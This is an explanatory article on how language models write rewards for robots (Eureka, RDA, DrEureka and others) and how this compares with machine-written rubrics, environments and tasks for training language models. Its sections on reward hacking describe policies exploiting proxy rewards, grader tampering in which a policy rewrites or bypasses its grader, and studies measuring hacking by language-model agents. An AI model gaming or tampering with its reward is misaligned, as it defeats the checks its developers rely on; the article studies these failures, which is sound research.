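# What robot reward design can teach about AI-written rubrics and environments for training language models

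## What is being compared, and in what terms?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores what it did, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to train simulated robots, and developers of language models use it to make their models better at mathematics and programming. In both fields, somebody has to decide what earns a high score. Since 2023, language models have taken over part of that job, writing scoring programs for robots and writing marking schemes, practice worlds and exercises for other language models. Researchers know a fair amount about how the robot work succeeds and fails, but it is less clear how much of this holds for language models, partly because the two groups of researchers describe similar problems in different words.

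### Policies and rewards

The system being trained is called the policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a robot hand, the situation is a set of joint angles and object positions, and the actions are motor commands. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

The reward is the number that the policy receives for its behaviour. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, give the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug: it receives positive reward for actions that bring the mug closer to its place in the sink and negative reward for breaking it. A training run is a long series of such attempts, with adjustments to the policy along the way. The algorithm tries to maximise the expected total,

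J(π; R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where π is the policy, R the reward function, sₜ and aₜ the state and the action at step t, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

A dense reward arrives at every step, such as one for each centimetre the mug moves toward the sink, while a sparse reward arrives only for final success. Sparse rewards are easy to state but hard to learn from, because an untrained robot almost never gets the mug into the sink and so receives no information about which of its failures came closest. Dense rewards provide that information, but the designer has to guess which intermediate steps matter. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said that the results were sub-optimal.

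A grader is anything that turns behaviour into a score. The score is a proxy reward because it stands in for what the designer wants.

### Four things that language models write

The first is reward code, a program that computes a robot's reward from the state of the simulator. In Eureka, the system of Ma and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 writes such programs and improves them over several rounds. One printed example concerns a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The program adds a term for how close the object is to that orientation and a term for how close the nearest fingertip is to the object, then subtracts a penalty for spin:

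reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty.

As printed, the spin penalty is zero up to an angular speed v of 0.5 and exp(−5(v − 0.5)) above that. Past the threshold, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from close to 1 to about 0.08 at a speed of 1, which is presumably the reverse of what was intended. The code runs and each line looks plausible, so reading a reward is a weak way to find out what it will teach.

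A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. Suppose a user asks how to carry insulin on a long flight (this example and the next two are invented). The rubric might give five points for a correct temperature range, three for a warning against freezing, and one for brevity. A second language model, called the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted sum is the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses a broader definition that also allows graded levels of performance and marking by a program or a learned reward model.

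A synthetic environment consists of a task, a setting to perform it in, and a grader, with some or all of it written by a language model. It might include a mock hotel booking system, a few commands for operating it, and an instruction to move one guest's reservation from Tuesday to Thursday. The grader here is a verifier, an ordinary program that checks the database afterwards and gives a reward if the guest has a room on Thursday and none on Tuesday.

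A self-generated task comes from the model being trained or from a copy of it. For example, the model might generate the problem "Find the smallest positive number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" and record 17 as the reference answer. It then attempts the problem many times, and an answer checker rewards the attempts whose final answer is 17.

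### The reward design problem

Robot researchers have a standard way to define a good reward. It goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), in which Singh, Lewis and Barto wanted to explain why animals find some things rewarding that do not directly help them reproduce. They separated the reward, which the learner tries to maximise, from a fitness function, which measures how well the learner has done.

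An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows that an agent can do better at a goal when its reward differs from that goal. A simulated agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that led to higher fitness than the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst.

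A reward that differs from the designer's goal can also serve that goal worse. In a second experiment in Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), the agent has to open boxes and eat the food inside before the food escapes. The best reward they found gave the agent a little credit for opening boxes, in addition to credit for eating. Some other rewards produced agents that kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less.

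Ma and colleagues adapted this framework to language models that write code. In their form a reward design problem has four elements:

- M, the world: its possible states, the available actions and the rules by which actions change states.
- 𝓡, the space of reward functions from which the designer chooses.
- A, the learning algorithm, which takes a reward R and returns the policy A(R) that results from training on it in M.
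- F, the fitness function, which gives a single number for the quality of a policy.

The aim is to find the reward whose trained policy scores highest on F:

R* = argmax F(A(R)), over all R in 𝓡.

Reward design involves two searches, one inside the other. The inner search is an ordinary training run, in which the policy improves on the reward R. The outer search compares rewards by the fitness F of the policies they produce. The policy never trains on F, and the designer can measure F only by submitting a finished policy, so evaluating each candidate reward requires a training run.

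Later papers have kept this formulation. *STRIDE* (2025), on humanoid robots, uses the same four elements, and *MLREF* (2026) states the same goal in slightly different notation. The formulation is narrower than the original in one respect. Singh and colleagues averaged fitness over a distribution of environments, while Eureka scores a policy in only one. A reward can therefore be excellent by this standard and still suit only one simulator and one learning algorithm.

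Ma and colleagues concede that F may not match human intent, and that for many open-ended tasks it may not exist. For a humanoid learning to run, they replaced F with a person's written comments. The resulting gait was a bit slower than that of the policy with the best automatically chosen reward, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) lets either the user or an automatic procedure supply F. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which concerns a racing game, assumes that the designer has no access to F during the search.

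With that caveat, the table compares the four cases on each of the four elements. Its entries are inferences from the definitions, and nobody has measured them.

| | World | Rewards to choose from | Learning algorithm | Fitness function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reward code | A simulator, fixed beforehand | Programs that read the simulator's state | Reinforcement learning, with a separate run for each candidate | Usually present, and separate from the reward |
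| Rubric and judge | Very thin: a prompt and a response | Lists of weighted criteria | Reinforcement learning on the rubric score | None built in |
| Synthetic environment and verifier | A language model writes some or all of it | Verifiers, often from the same author as the world | Reinforcement learning on the verifier's result | None built in |
| Self-generated task | The policy, or a copy, writes the problems | An answer check for each problem | Reinforcement learning, with a learner that also supplies its own problems | None built in |

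All four have a learning algorithm and something that acts as a reward, but they differ in the last column. Shan and Shao define a rubric-guided system by five components: the policy, a general distribution over criteria, a generator that writes rubrics, an evaluator that marks each criterion, and a rule for combining the marks. None of the five scores the finished policy independently of the rubric. A developer can run an outside benchmark after training, and if the developer uses the result to choose between rubrics, the benchmark serves as F. That step is an addition to the method, whereas Eureka cannot run without F or some human substitute for it.

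The first column also matters for synthetic environments and self-generated tasks. A robot's reward code can be wrong about its environment, but somebody else has built and tested that environment. When a language model writes both the environment and the verifier, the same misunderstanding can enter both, and the verifier will then fail to detect it.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving what the designer wanted, or while damaging it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gives the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward with a true reward, which is assumed to capture what the designer cares about. The proxy is unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. In symbols, if J(π′; P) > J(π; P), then J(π′; T) ≥ J(π; T), where P is the proxy reward,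 T is the true reward, and J(π; R) is the expected return of policy π under reward R.

Hardly any proxy is unhackable when every stochastic policy is available. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can then be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts. If two non-constant reward functions have different directions, some change in behaviour raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. Proving that a proxy is hackable shows what some policy could do, but leaves open whether training will find that policy.

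The definition is also strict for practical use, since any loss of true reward, however small, makes a proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes a threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy. In its driving example, the base policy is typical human driving. For a language model, a natural choice would be the model before reinforcement learning. This definition excludes a policy that games the proxy but does no worse than the base policy, which the everyday meaning of reward hacking includes.

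Neither definition locates the fault, and the remedy depends on where the fault lies. Five patterns cover most of the ground:

- Omitted requirement: the reward leaves out something the designer wanted.
- Grader error: the grader credits behaviour that does not meet its own stated criterion.
- Environment flaw: a bug in the task world lets the policy collect reward without doing the task.
- Grader tampering: the policy alters or bypasses the grader.
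- Invalid task: the task has no solution, or its reference answer is wrong.

When a task is invalid, unlike in the other cases, the policy may not be at fault. If the reference answer to the remainder problem were wrongly listed as 27, an honest attempt would receive no reward. Researchers sometimes build such tasks on purpose. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures hacking on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so only a program that cheats can pass.

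*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses a different classification, with six categories. One of them, reward tampering, includes both rewriting the reward calculation and exploiting a bug in it. The two are worth separating when a language model wrote the calculation, because a better-written grader would fix the bug but would do little to stop a policy from rewriting the file. The list has no category for the invalid task, which is understandable for Atari games and simulated walkers, where the task was already sound.

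### The evidence for a comparison

There appears to be no published study that trains both robot controllers and language models under one protocol, with a language model writing the rewards for both. The evidence comes from two literatures whose experiments were mostly separate. The robot literature includes controlled comparisons. For example, Ma and colleagues tested machine-written rewards against expert-written ones on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot.

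Some research covers both language models and the simulated environments used in earlier reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, small artificial environments built in 2017 to study the safety of reinforcement learning systems, for language models. It concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising proxies with capable models. This is good evidence that reward hacking persists when the policy is a language model, but gridworlds have no physics to exploit, and people designed these ones. Shihab and colleagues tested automatic detectors of reward hacking on 15 environments, including simulated robot bodies, and a later version of their work, on evaluator stress tests, also covers language models. They study how to detect hacking and do not compare rewards from different authors.

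Dharna and colleagues cover the widest range, with 26 first-hand accounts from many parts of machine learning. They selected cases for being surprising, so the collection can show that a behaviour happens but not how often.

Most parallels between robots and language models are therefore inferences from a shared structure. Even when studies in both fields measure something under the same name, their figures can't be compared directly, because a hack rate, for example, depends on the policy, the grader, the amount of training and what the experimenters counted as a hack.

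## How does a language model write and improve a robot's reward?

Ma and colleagues built Eureka to automate the outer of the two searches in reward design. A language model proposes the rewards, and F determines which one the model revises next. Most later systems for writing robot rewards keep this loop and change one or two of its steps.

### One round of the search

The language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, receives a short description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. A script extracts this code, which shows the model what variables a reward could use. For the humanoid, these include the torso's position and velocity and the joint angles. The prompt omits the reward that human engineers had already written for the task. Its remaining, generic instructions require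 the reward program to return the total reward and a list of its separate components, using only variables that exist in the simulator.

Eureka samples 16 programs independently from this prompt. Some don't run, but if each had an 80% chance of failing, all 16 would fail only about 3% of the time (0.8¹⁶). Ma and colleagues got at least one working program in the first round for every environment they tried.

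Each working program is then used as the reward for training a policy from scratch with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. F scores the trained policy and is usually much simpler than the reward. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise. For a robot hand turning an object, F counts consecutive successes in reaching the target orientation.

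The program with the highest F goes into the next prompt with a text summary of its training run, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The summary gives the values of F and every reward component at ten points during training, plus the maximum, mean and minimum of each. From F alone, the model could tell how well a reward worked but not which part was responsible. The prompt also explains how to interpret the numbers. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes during training, the policy is failing to improve it, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it.

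GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, and the process repeats. The prompt keeps only the latest winner and its summary, so GPT-4 has no record of earlier attempts. After five rounds, Eureka returns the program with the highest F from any round.

### What the rewrites change

Ma and colleagues illustrate the process with the hand that turns an object. The first version of the reward has two terms. One is exp(−20d), where d is 0 when the object is aligned with the target and grows as it turns away. The other adds the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, which, as printed, rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object.

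The revisions are of three types:

- Rescaling: the 20 in the rotation term becomes 30. At d = 0.1 the term falls from about 0.14 to 0.05, so the object has to be closer to the target to earn much.
- Reshaping: the fingertip distance x becomes exp(−10x), which is highest when a finger touches the object.
- Adding: a penalty for spin appears, and each term gets a weight.

The revisions correct one reversed term but introduce another. In the resulting formula, quoted earlier, the spin penalty shrinks as the object spins faster.

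A log from a similar task shows how GPT-4 revised a reward in response to a summary. The best reward from the first round contained only the rotation term. GPT-4 judged that term mostly adequate and added a penalty for spinning faster than 5, with the stated aim of making the motion more stable. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. But the new penalty has the same reversed shape, so an object spinning well above that speed receives almost no penalty. It's doubtful that the penalty raised the score by making the motion more stable. Some of the gain may also be luck, because each candidate had only one training run.

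In a second log, for the running humanoid, the summary was more clearly useful. The reward's velocity term, the exponential of forward speed, climbed as high as 235, while its posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 identified the posture term as having little effect. It divided speed by 5 and torso height by 10 before taking exponentials, and added a penalty for energy use. At the same speed and height, the velocity term would now be about 3 and the posture term about 1.1, making them comparable in scale. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

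### The search budget

Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches for each task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates. That makes 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 policies per task, or somewhat fewer when some programs fail to run. They then ran training five more times with the final reward and reported the average result. Other papers sometimes count only one search. *MLREF*, for example, gives Eureka's total training budget as 80 (5 × 16).

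One search took less than a day on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs. This speed depends on Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on GPUs and makes policy learning up to a thousand times faster. Training a large language model 400 times to compare rewards would cost far more.

### How well the rewards worked

In 2023, Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, which include walking, flying and hand control, and on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, such as opening scissors or pouring from a kettle. They compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 (83%). In the abstract, this result appears as outperforming experts on 83% of tasks, but the count includes ties.

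The average gain was 52% on a normalised scale:

normalised score = (Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|.

Here "Sparse" is the result of training directly on F, and "Human" is the result of training on the expert reward. If training on F gives 2, the expert reward gives 6 and Eureka gives 8, the normalised score is 6/4 = 1.5, a gain of 50%. Because a few tasks had extreme values, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One of the printed rewards for opening the cabinet scores 11.98 without this limit.

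It is unclear whether the comparison was fair. Engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit the expert rewards, which should have favoured the experts. But Eureka's result for each task was the best of five searches, which used F to choose among hundreds of candidates, and the expert rewards had no comparable search in this experiment.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Sampling 32 programs at once gave worse results than two rounds of 16, so revision helps beyond adding more samples. When GPT-4 saw only the values of F, without the component summaries, normalised scores on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6% on average, with larger losses for more complex robots. The 28.6% figure averages over the independent searches, whereas the headline results take the best one.

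Eureka can also start from an expert reward. On the kettle task, the expert reward led to a success rate of 0.11, and one round of revision raised the rate to 0.91. On all the tasks that Ma and colleagues selected for this test, Eureka starting from the expert reward did better than either the expert reward or Eureka alone. Their explanation is that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at turning them into a reward.

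### Rewards that differ from human ones

Successful machine-written rewards often resemble expert ones very little. For each Eureka reward on the Isaac tasks, Ma and colleagues computed both that reward and the expert reward at every step of a training run, then measured the correlation between them. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the Eureka reward produced a much better policy than the expert reward did.

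Ma and colleagues take the negative correlations as evidence that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design. The two examples they print support this to different degrees. In the cabinet task, where the correlation was −0.30, the reward includes exp(20x), where x is how far the door has opened. When the door is open far enough for F to count the task as done, this term equals about 2,440, while the two terms for gripping the handle can't exceed 1 each. The reward gives far more weight to the outcome than to careful intermediate steps, which is a sensible choice.

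The other example, for a hand turning an object, had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. Its code compares orientations with a product that is 1 or −1 when the object is aligned with the target and 0 when it is half a turn away. As printed, the rotation term reaches its maximum of about 1.65 only when the product is −1, and it is 1 when the product is either 1 or 0. The reward therefore gives full credit for only one of two equivalent numerical descriptions of success, and scores the other the same as facing the wrong way. This looks more like an accident that worked than a new principle. Eureka's selection doesn't depend on which it is, since Eureka keeps whatever scores well on F.

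### F and the best checkpoint

F strongly affects the result of the search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of reward-writing methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, includes a round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and all of them passed the code checks. The policy trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the one trained with the worst never succeeded.

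Choosing the candidate reward with the highest F protects against mistakes in the reward only if they lower F. If a reward for walking leaves out balance and the robot falls over, F will be low and that reward will lose. But if the reward and F both leave out the same requirement, choosing by F won't catch the mistake. For example, if F measures only speed, a reward that trains a robot to run fast while damaging its joints will win.

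Ma and colleagues evaluate each policy at ten checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training, and take the highest value of the task metric. They then average these peaks over five training runs to get the final score. They use the same rule for every method, so it doesn't obviously favour Eureka. But a policy that rises to a score of 10 and then falls to 2 gets the same result as one that rises to 10 and stays there.

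The scores within the search follow a similar rule. In the log for the hand, the score of 9.29 is the maximum recorded during training, and the last snapshot shows 8.83. That drop is small and could be noise, but a policy that first learns a task and later finds a way to exploit its reward would also peak and then decline, and the reported maximum would not show the decline. Keeping the best checkpoint is reasonable for someone who wants a working robot controller, but it requires an F that scores the best checkpoint highest.

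### Templates and written feedback

Two other systems from 2023 give the language model a different role. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, restrict it to a template. One model fills in a standard description of the desired movement, and a second turns the description into calls to a fixed set of reward functions. The reward always has the form

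R = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ),

where rᵢ measures how far the robot is from some target, such as a torso height, nᵢ turns that error into a non-negative number, and wᵢ is a weight. The language model chooses the targets and weights but can't invent new kinds of term.

Yu and colleagues use a planner instead of training a policy. The planner continually recomputes the robot's next movements to maximise the reward, so the user can immediately watch the behaviour and ask for changes. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot arm with a hand, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model combined ready-made skills.

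Yu and colleagues designed their template-based system for a planner. Ma and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning and found that it did well on simple tasks and poorly on complex ones. Its reward for the humanoid consisted of a target height, a target speed and a direction, and its normalised score was 0. Because the system was built for a planner, the test is better evidence about templates than about the original system.

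*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write free-form code, as Eureka does, but a person replaces F. After each training run, the user watches a video of the robot and describes what is wrong. In one example, the instruction was for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, but the robot ended up upside down. After a one-sentence correction, the model wrote a new reward, and with the next policy the robot lay down as the user wanted.

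Even without feedback, the generated rewards did about as well as expert ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Feedback helped with a harder task, stacking one cube on another. When the model had started with a worked example of a reward from another task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly one. The improvement was smaller when it had started without an example. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, although they followed a rule of looking only at the videos and learning curves.

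### Screening rewards before full training

Training a policy for every candidate reward takes more compute than any other part of Eureka. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the revision to stages that need less compute. Its robot has to cross a space with up to 20 moving people without hitting anyone.

In the first stage, Zhao and colleagues score candidate rewards without any training, using 100 stored scenarios with ten possible robot paths each. A simple rule ranks the paths in each scenario by success first, then progress, then collision avoidance. Each candidate reward also ranks the paths, and its score is the average rank correlation between its rankings and the rule's. A language model uses these scores to revise eight candidates over ten generations. Each generation takes minutes of ordinary processor time.

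The second stage trains a small policy on each candidate for 8,000 steps and repeats this for 16 rounds of revision. The third stage trains full policies for 10 million steps each, over three rounds. The number of candidates stays at eight, so the third stage takes 24 full training runs, compared with up to 80 in one Eureka search. The second stage's 128 runs together use about a million steps, a tenth of one full run.

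| Reward used | Success rate, people behave unpredictably | Success rate, people behave predictably |
|---|---|---|
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 94.0% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 92.7% |

All four rows use the same policy architecture and training procedure. CARD, another automatic method, also checks candidate rewards against stored trajectories before using them in training. Eureka did worse than the hand-written reward in both settings, so the 2023 results do not guarantee that it beats an expert on a new task with a different language model. EvoNav used 9.2 hours of GPU time, compared with 36 for CARD. Zhao and colleagues do not report Eureka's GPU time.

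Most of EvoNav's gain in success rate came before full training. Around unpredictable people, the success rate was 90.1% with rewards from the first stage and 92.9% with rewards from the second. The third stage added only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, but it reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% of attempts.

The method works only if a reward that does well in a test that uses little compute also does well after full training. Zhao and colleagues say to check this with rank correlations between stages, but the evidence they present is that the overall distributions of performance look similar. Distributions can match even if the best rewards at one stage are the worst at another. The first stage is also limited because it tests a reward on stored paths, and a policy trained on that reward can find behaviour that none of those paths contains.

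*MLREF*, which builds new rewards out of parts of earlier ones, relies on a similar assumption. It trains for 3,000 epochs on each candidate during the search and for 20,000 epochs only on the final reward.

### Other changes to the loop

Eureka keeps only the latest winning reward, which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RF-Agent* wastes information and lets the search get stuck. They store every reward in a tree, along with its score and training summary. The system chooses which reward to revise based on how well it and the rewards derived from it have scored, how rarely that branch has been explored, and the language model's own estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert-level policy. This estimate helps early on, when every candidate scores close to zero. The model may then adjust the reward's weights, change its structure, borrow terms from successful rewards elsewhere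 in the tree, or write a reward unlike any tried so far. Gao and colleagues report better results than Eureka on 17 tasks.

*RDA* (2026) replaces the numerical summary with feedback from a vision-language model, which looks at images of the robot's behaviour, works out what went wrong and judges which parts of the task are complete. The model also rates how fully the robot completed the task, and this rating replaces the fitness function F. The method can therefore be used on tasks for which nobody has written a fitness function, as long as success is visible.

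*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that many such additions matter less than their inventors hoped. It rebuilt 14 methods in one framework and compared six of them, giving each the same number of training runs. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and combines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The other methods were hard to tell apart. RDA was more erratic on tasks such as bathing a patient, possibly because images do not show whether the robot has succeeded. Additional rounds helped less and less for all methods. The paper suggests this is because most rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

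They then tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. Two of these, summarising the feedback and judging candidates by task success, are central ideas in Eureka. A third, showing the model the last four attempts, gives some support to Gao and colleagues' complaint about lost history. The clearest gain came from keeping the checkpoint at which the policy scored highest on its own reward, whereas Eureka uses the task metric to find the peak. Choosing by the policy's own reward protects against unstable training, but it would not protect against reward hacking, because a policy that exploits its reward scores higher on it.

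With stronger language models, researchers have started to let the model choose the winner as well. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a version of Eureka run by GPT-6 Astra, with two rounds of two candidates. The search was kept this small to match the budget of the other methods in the study, so it is not evidence that four training runs are enough. More importantly, the model builds the task environment and the evaluator before it writes any rewards, then compares the trained policies itself instead of following a fixed rule. In the original Eureka, people wrote both the environment and F before the search began.

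## What goes wrong with machine-written robot rewards?

The best-documented failures of machine-written robot rewards involve a requirement that F leaves out. For example, in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-5 as the language model. The task was for a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. The humanoid learned to throw the package instead. This passed the benchmark's success test, which checks only whether the package ends up within 0.1 m of the target.

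### Success without following the instruction

Lee and colleagues compared Eureka with their own system, RDA, and with rewards handwritten by the benchmarks' developers. They used 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, such as plugging in a charger, and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench: pushing objects, moving a package, exiting through a door, and shooting a basketball layup. Each task had three training runs with different random seeds.

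Eureka and RDA used the same language model, GPT-5, with the same instructions and training budget. Each search ran for five rounds, with four candidate rewards per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench. They differed in the feedback GPT-5 received between rounds. Both provided statistics for each reward component, and RDA also provided images of the robot's attempts.

The success rate comes from each benchmark's own test. The alignment rate measures how closely the robot followed the instruction. GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy, four times per video, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the average to a maximum of 1.

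| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

On the short tabletop tasks, Eureka's two rates agree, probably because there are few unintended ways to do something like plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often than RDA but followed the instructions much less closely. The rewards written by people did worst on both measures.

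HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so the requirement to push came from Lee and colleagues. They gave Eureka the same instruction, so GPT-5 could have built the requirement into its rewards. But Eureka selected candidates only by success rate, so selection ignored the requirement even if some candidates included it.

### How RDA repaired a reward

RDA's early rewards had a similar fault. Within the first two rounds, the humanoid delivered the package every time, but by leaning on the box with its torso, and the alignment rate was only 0.30. GPT-5 detected from the images and logged reward values that the hands were barely touching the box. It rewrote that part of the task description to require both hands, then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the smaller of the two hand-contact scores. If the hands score 0.9 and 0.1, the robot keeps a tenth of the forward reward, whereas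 multiplying by the average would have left it half. By the last round, the alignment rate had reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka on the same task.

The repaired reward, as printed, can still give a high "contact" score when the robot touches nothing. The score depends on the distance between each hand and a point at the centre of the box's rear face, so a hand hovering 2 cm from that point scores about 0.9. Lee and colleagues do not report a policy that exploited this.

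Another printed reward for the package task gives up to 1.10 at every step for posture, contact and progress, plus a one-time 8 for success. At the discount factor used here, 0.98, a steady 0.16 per step has the same value as the success reward, since 0.16/(1 − 0.98) = 8. If success ends the attempt, a robot standing beside an almost-delivered package can get more reward by waiting than by finishing. In one printed trajectory, the robot stays pressed against the box near the target until time runs out, although imprecise control could also explain this.

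RDA had trouble when the rewards for different stages of a task conflicted. In the basketball task, rewards for catching the ball consistently discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it at the hoop. The policy failed to learn the task and showed no sign of exploiting a loophole.

### Video scores as a rubric

To choose between rewards, RDA divides the instruction into subtasks, and GPT-5 marks each one as failed (0), partly done (0.5) or done (1). In the printed package trajectory, two of the seven subtasks are marked done and five partly done, for an average of 0.64. RDA averages these marks over three attempts per policy and keeps the reward whose policy scores highest.

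This closely resembles a rubric with seven equally weighted criteria. However, RDA uses the marks to choose between rewards, while the policy trains on reward code. In a HumanoidBench search, GPT-5 has only 40 candidates to choose from, so its marking mistakes have few chances to affect the result. A policy trained directly on the marks could try far more behaviours and would learn to repeat any that GPT-5 wrongly credited. This comparison is an inference from the two designs, because Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on the marks.

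There are reasons to be cautious about the alignment rates. RDA selects rewards by asking one OpenAI model whether the robot followed the instruction, and the evaluation then asks another OpenAI model nearly the same question. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the evaluation to reduce bias, but if the two models make the same mistakes, RDA will look better than it is. They report no human alignment ratings that could settle this. The scale is also unclear, because they say they divided the 1-to-5 ratings by 5, which cannot give a result below 0.2, yet they report 0.08 for the hand-written reward on the package task.

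The success rates are better evidence that the images helped, because they do not depend on GPT-4.1. On the charger and package tasks, Lee and colleagues added parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time. Starting each round from the previous round's best policy raised average success from 0.50 to 0.55. Analysing images then raised it to 0.83, and dividing the task into subtasks raised it to 1.0.

The original Eureka study offers some human evidence that the fitness function F can fail to capture what people want. Most of its 20 viewers preferred the slower gait shaped by a person's comments. The test was small and covered only one task, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgement of a video.

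### From the simulator to a real robot

A simulator can also reward behaviour that fails on real hardware. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DrEureka* with a small four-legged robot that had to walk at 2 metres per second. They ran Eureka with GPT-4 twice, once with the task alone and once with an added safety instruction. The instruction was to move steadily and smoothly, keep the torso at a height of about 0.34 m, keep the body level and keep the joints within their limits.

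Without the safety instruction, the robot reached 1.83 m/s in simulation by dragging three feet and its hip along the ground. On a real track, it fell on its face at the starting line. With the instruction, it reached 1.70 m/s in simulation and walked at an average of 1.21 m/s on the real track.

Selecting by F would have picked the wrong gait. Its value at each step was exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the forward speed, so a steady 1.83 m/s gives 0.89 per step and 1.70 m/s gives 0.70. Ma and colleagues anticipated that a search that selects on simulated performance would tend to favour rewards without safety terms, because those terms reduce speed.

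The two rewards also have different structures. The one written without the instruction adds a term for speed and subtracts penalties for abrupt actions and body rotation, but has no term for torso height or posture. The other multiplies factors for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If the torso is 0.14 m too low, the height factor is exp(−5 × 0.14), or about 0.5, which halves the whole reward. If any joint exceeds its limit, the reward is zero, so the robot can't compensate for an unsafe movement by going faster.

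GPT-4 wrote both rewards, but people wrote the safety instruction and supplied the torso height. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 can turn stated safety requirements into effective code, but weaker evidence that it would think of those requirements itself.

Ma and colleagues then used GPT-4 to set up domain randomisation, a technique that varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy does not depend on one exact set of conditions. The procedure has three steps:

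1. A program changes one physical property at a time, such as friction or the robot's mass, and records the range over which the already trained policy still works.
2. GPT-4 receives these ranges and chooses which properties to vary and by how much, usually within narrower limits.
3. Training starts again under the chosen conditions. GPT-4 proposes 16 sets of conditions, and each one produces a separate policy.

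The program tested changes in gravity of up to 10 m/s² in either direction, and the policy still worked with changes of up to 1 m/s². In a printed example, GPT-4 chose 0.2 m/s², which it described as enough to represent minor slopes.

| Reward | Variation in the simulator's physics | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| With safety instruction | None | 1.21 |
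| With safety instruction | Ranges chosen by human experts | 1.35 |
| With safety instruction | Full ranges from step 1 | 1.43 |
| With safety instruction | GPT-4's choices, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| With safety instruction | GPT-4's choices without the ranges from step 1, average of 16 | 0.09 |
| Hand-written | Ranges chosen by human experts | 1.32 |

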